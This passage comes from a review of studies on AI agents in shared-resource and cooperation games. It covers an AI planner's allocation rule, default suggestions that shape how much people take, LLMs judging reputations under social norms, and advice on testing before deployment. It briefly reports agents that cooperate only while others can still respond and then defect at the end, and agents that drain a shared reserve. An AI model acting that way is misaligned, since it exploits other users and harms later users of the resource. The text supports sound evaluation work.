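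The players were simulated and tended to imitate neighbors who earned more. Players whose resources fell too low could no longer contribute, even if willing. Cooperation collapsed to nearly zero when shares were equal. Shares proportional to contributions kept cooperation at about half but left holdings very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The trained planner achieved almost full cooperation with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

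Oin and colleagues then turned the planner's behavior into a simpler rule based on how many connections each member had. The rule protected members with few connections from running out, rewarded contributions among those in the middle, and redistributed from the best-connected members. People commonly consider both equal and proportional shares fair, so an allocator that imitated human ideas of fairness could easily choose one of them and damage the resource. But the advantage of the planner's rule depends on how the simulated players learn, and real people may respond differently.

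An allocator can also influence people without dividing anything, by suggesting how much to take. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested such defaults on 412 people, without any AI. Groups of four played ten rounds in which each person took between 1 and 30 tokens from a resource that renewed completely every round. A person who took *x* tokens when the group took *X* in total earned

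*x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*).

Each player earned 13.2 units if everyone took 11 and nothing if everyone took 23. Purely self-interested players would settle at about 18 and earn 9 each.

For the first five rounds, some groups saw a preselected amount of 11 and others 23, which they could change. A control group had to choose an amount without a default. These were the average amounts taken:

| Default in rounds 1–5 | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10, without a default |
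|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| None | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| 23 tokens | 18.8 | 16.9 |

The high default raised consumption for as long as it was in place, while the low default reduced it only in the first few rounds. Once the defaults disappeared, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The high default mainly affected people who had seemed cooperative in an earlier task, and the low default affected the more selfish ones.

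A water company's assistant that suggests a modest amount each day may thus have little lasting effect, while a careless suggestion could do more harm. But defaults may have a larger effect in automated systems than in the experiment, where participants faced the choice every round. Someone who lets an agent order water or electricity may not look at its settings for months.

### Judging who behaved badly

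An adviser's view of what counts as bad behavior influences cooperation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Each description included whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation. The models then judged whether the person who had helped or refused now deserved a good or bad reputation.

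All but one of the models generally agreed that helping people with good reputations is good and refusing to help them is bad. They disagreed about people with bad reputations. As with selecting training data, the hard part is telling exploitation from justified retaliation.

Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four norms from earlier research. They simulated 100 people who could help each other at a cost, with the recipient gaining five times as much as the helper lost. People tended to copy strategies that earned more. In the table, everyone shares the same opinion of each person:

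| Norm | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | How often people help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and its norm produced the most cooperation.

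But when people didn't compare their opinions of each other, cooperation under Llama's norm fell to almost zero. If you refuse to help someone you think is bad, an observer who thinks that person is good may conclude that you are bad, and such disagreements then spread. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image score, produced only moderate cooperation but held up better because it ignores the recipient's reputation. A central rating system and a private assistant on each person's phone may therefore need to judge the same refusal differently.

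Prompts could change the models' norms, but not always for the better. Telling models to maximize cooperation moved them toward image score, which helps when opinions are private but is far from the best norm when everyone shares them. The models' judgments also varied with the type of help and with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, which is a serious problem for any system that rates real people.

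These percentages are not forecasts, because Pires and colleagues assumed that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict. No experiment has yet shown that people do this, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The evidence that models disagree is stronger, since it comes from their actual answers.

### What to test before deployment

An AI agent that draws on a shared resource needs a long test. In the 24-round energy game run by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, heavy use of the reserve eventually forced agents to fall back on the public grid. Under the worst scarcity, agents drew 93% to 99% of that fallback energy in the second half of the game, so a twelve-round test would have missed almost all of it. But the average reserve had already dropped below its most productive level by rounds five to seven, so testers should track the resource itself as well as whether users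 get what they need.

Testers should also vary demand relative to supply, and include the worst shortage the system is likely to face. The same models would all have passed with a plentiful supply, and making the reserve renew quickly didn't help when demand rose in proportion.

Tests should pair the model with copies of itself and with players that always defect, defect once and then cooperate, or search for weaknesses. Willis and colleagues suggest replacing a model's cooperative strategies with selfish ones a few at a time, in groups of different sizes. Ideally, the group's earnings decline gradually rather than collapsing after the first few replacements. Because the strategies in their study are written as programs, developers can also read them and reject dangerous ones before anyone uses them.

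Testing an agent with a known last round can show whether it cooperates only while others can still respond, as some of the agents Affonso tested did. But taking everything in the last round is sometimes harmless. In Willis and colleagues' resource game, it gives the group its highest total, because leftover stock is worth nothing. Using up credits just before they reset may be equally harmless. Emptying a reservoir at the end of a contract would hurt later users, so the test should count what the agent leaves for them.

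AI allocators and advisers need to be tested with people, because their effects depend on how people respond. Tests of an allocator should measure inequality and how many users drop out, as well as total use. For an adviser, testers should change the names in otherwise identical cases and check the norm it applies, both when reputations are shared and when they are private.

Developers should repeat the tests for every new version, because cooperation rates have risen and fallen sharply between generations of the same model family. Norms can change too, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged people's refusals quite differently even though Anthropic had similar ethical goals for both. When several organizations share a resource, one company's update changes the partners that the others' agents face. Reid and colleagues recommend that such organizations test their agents together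 in a simulated environment, and an update to any of the agents would be a reason to repeat those tests.
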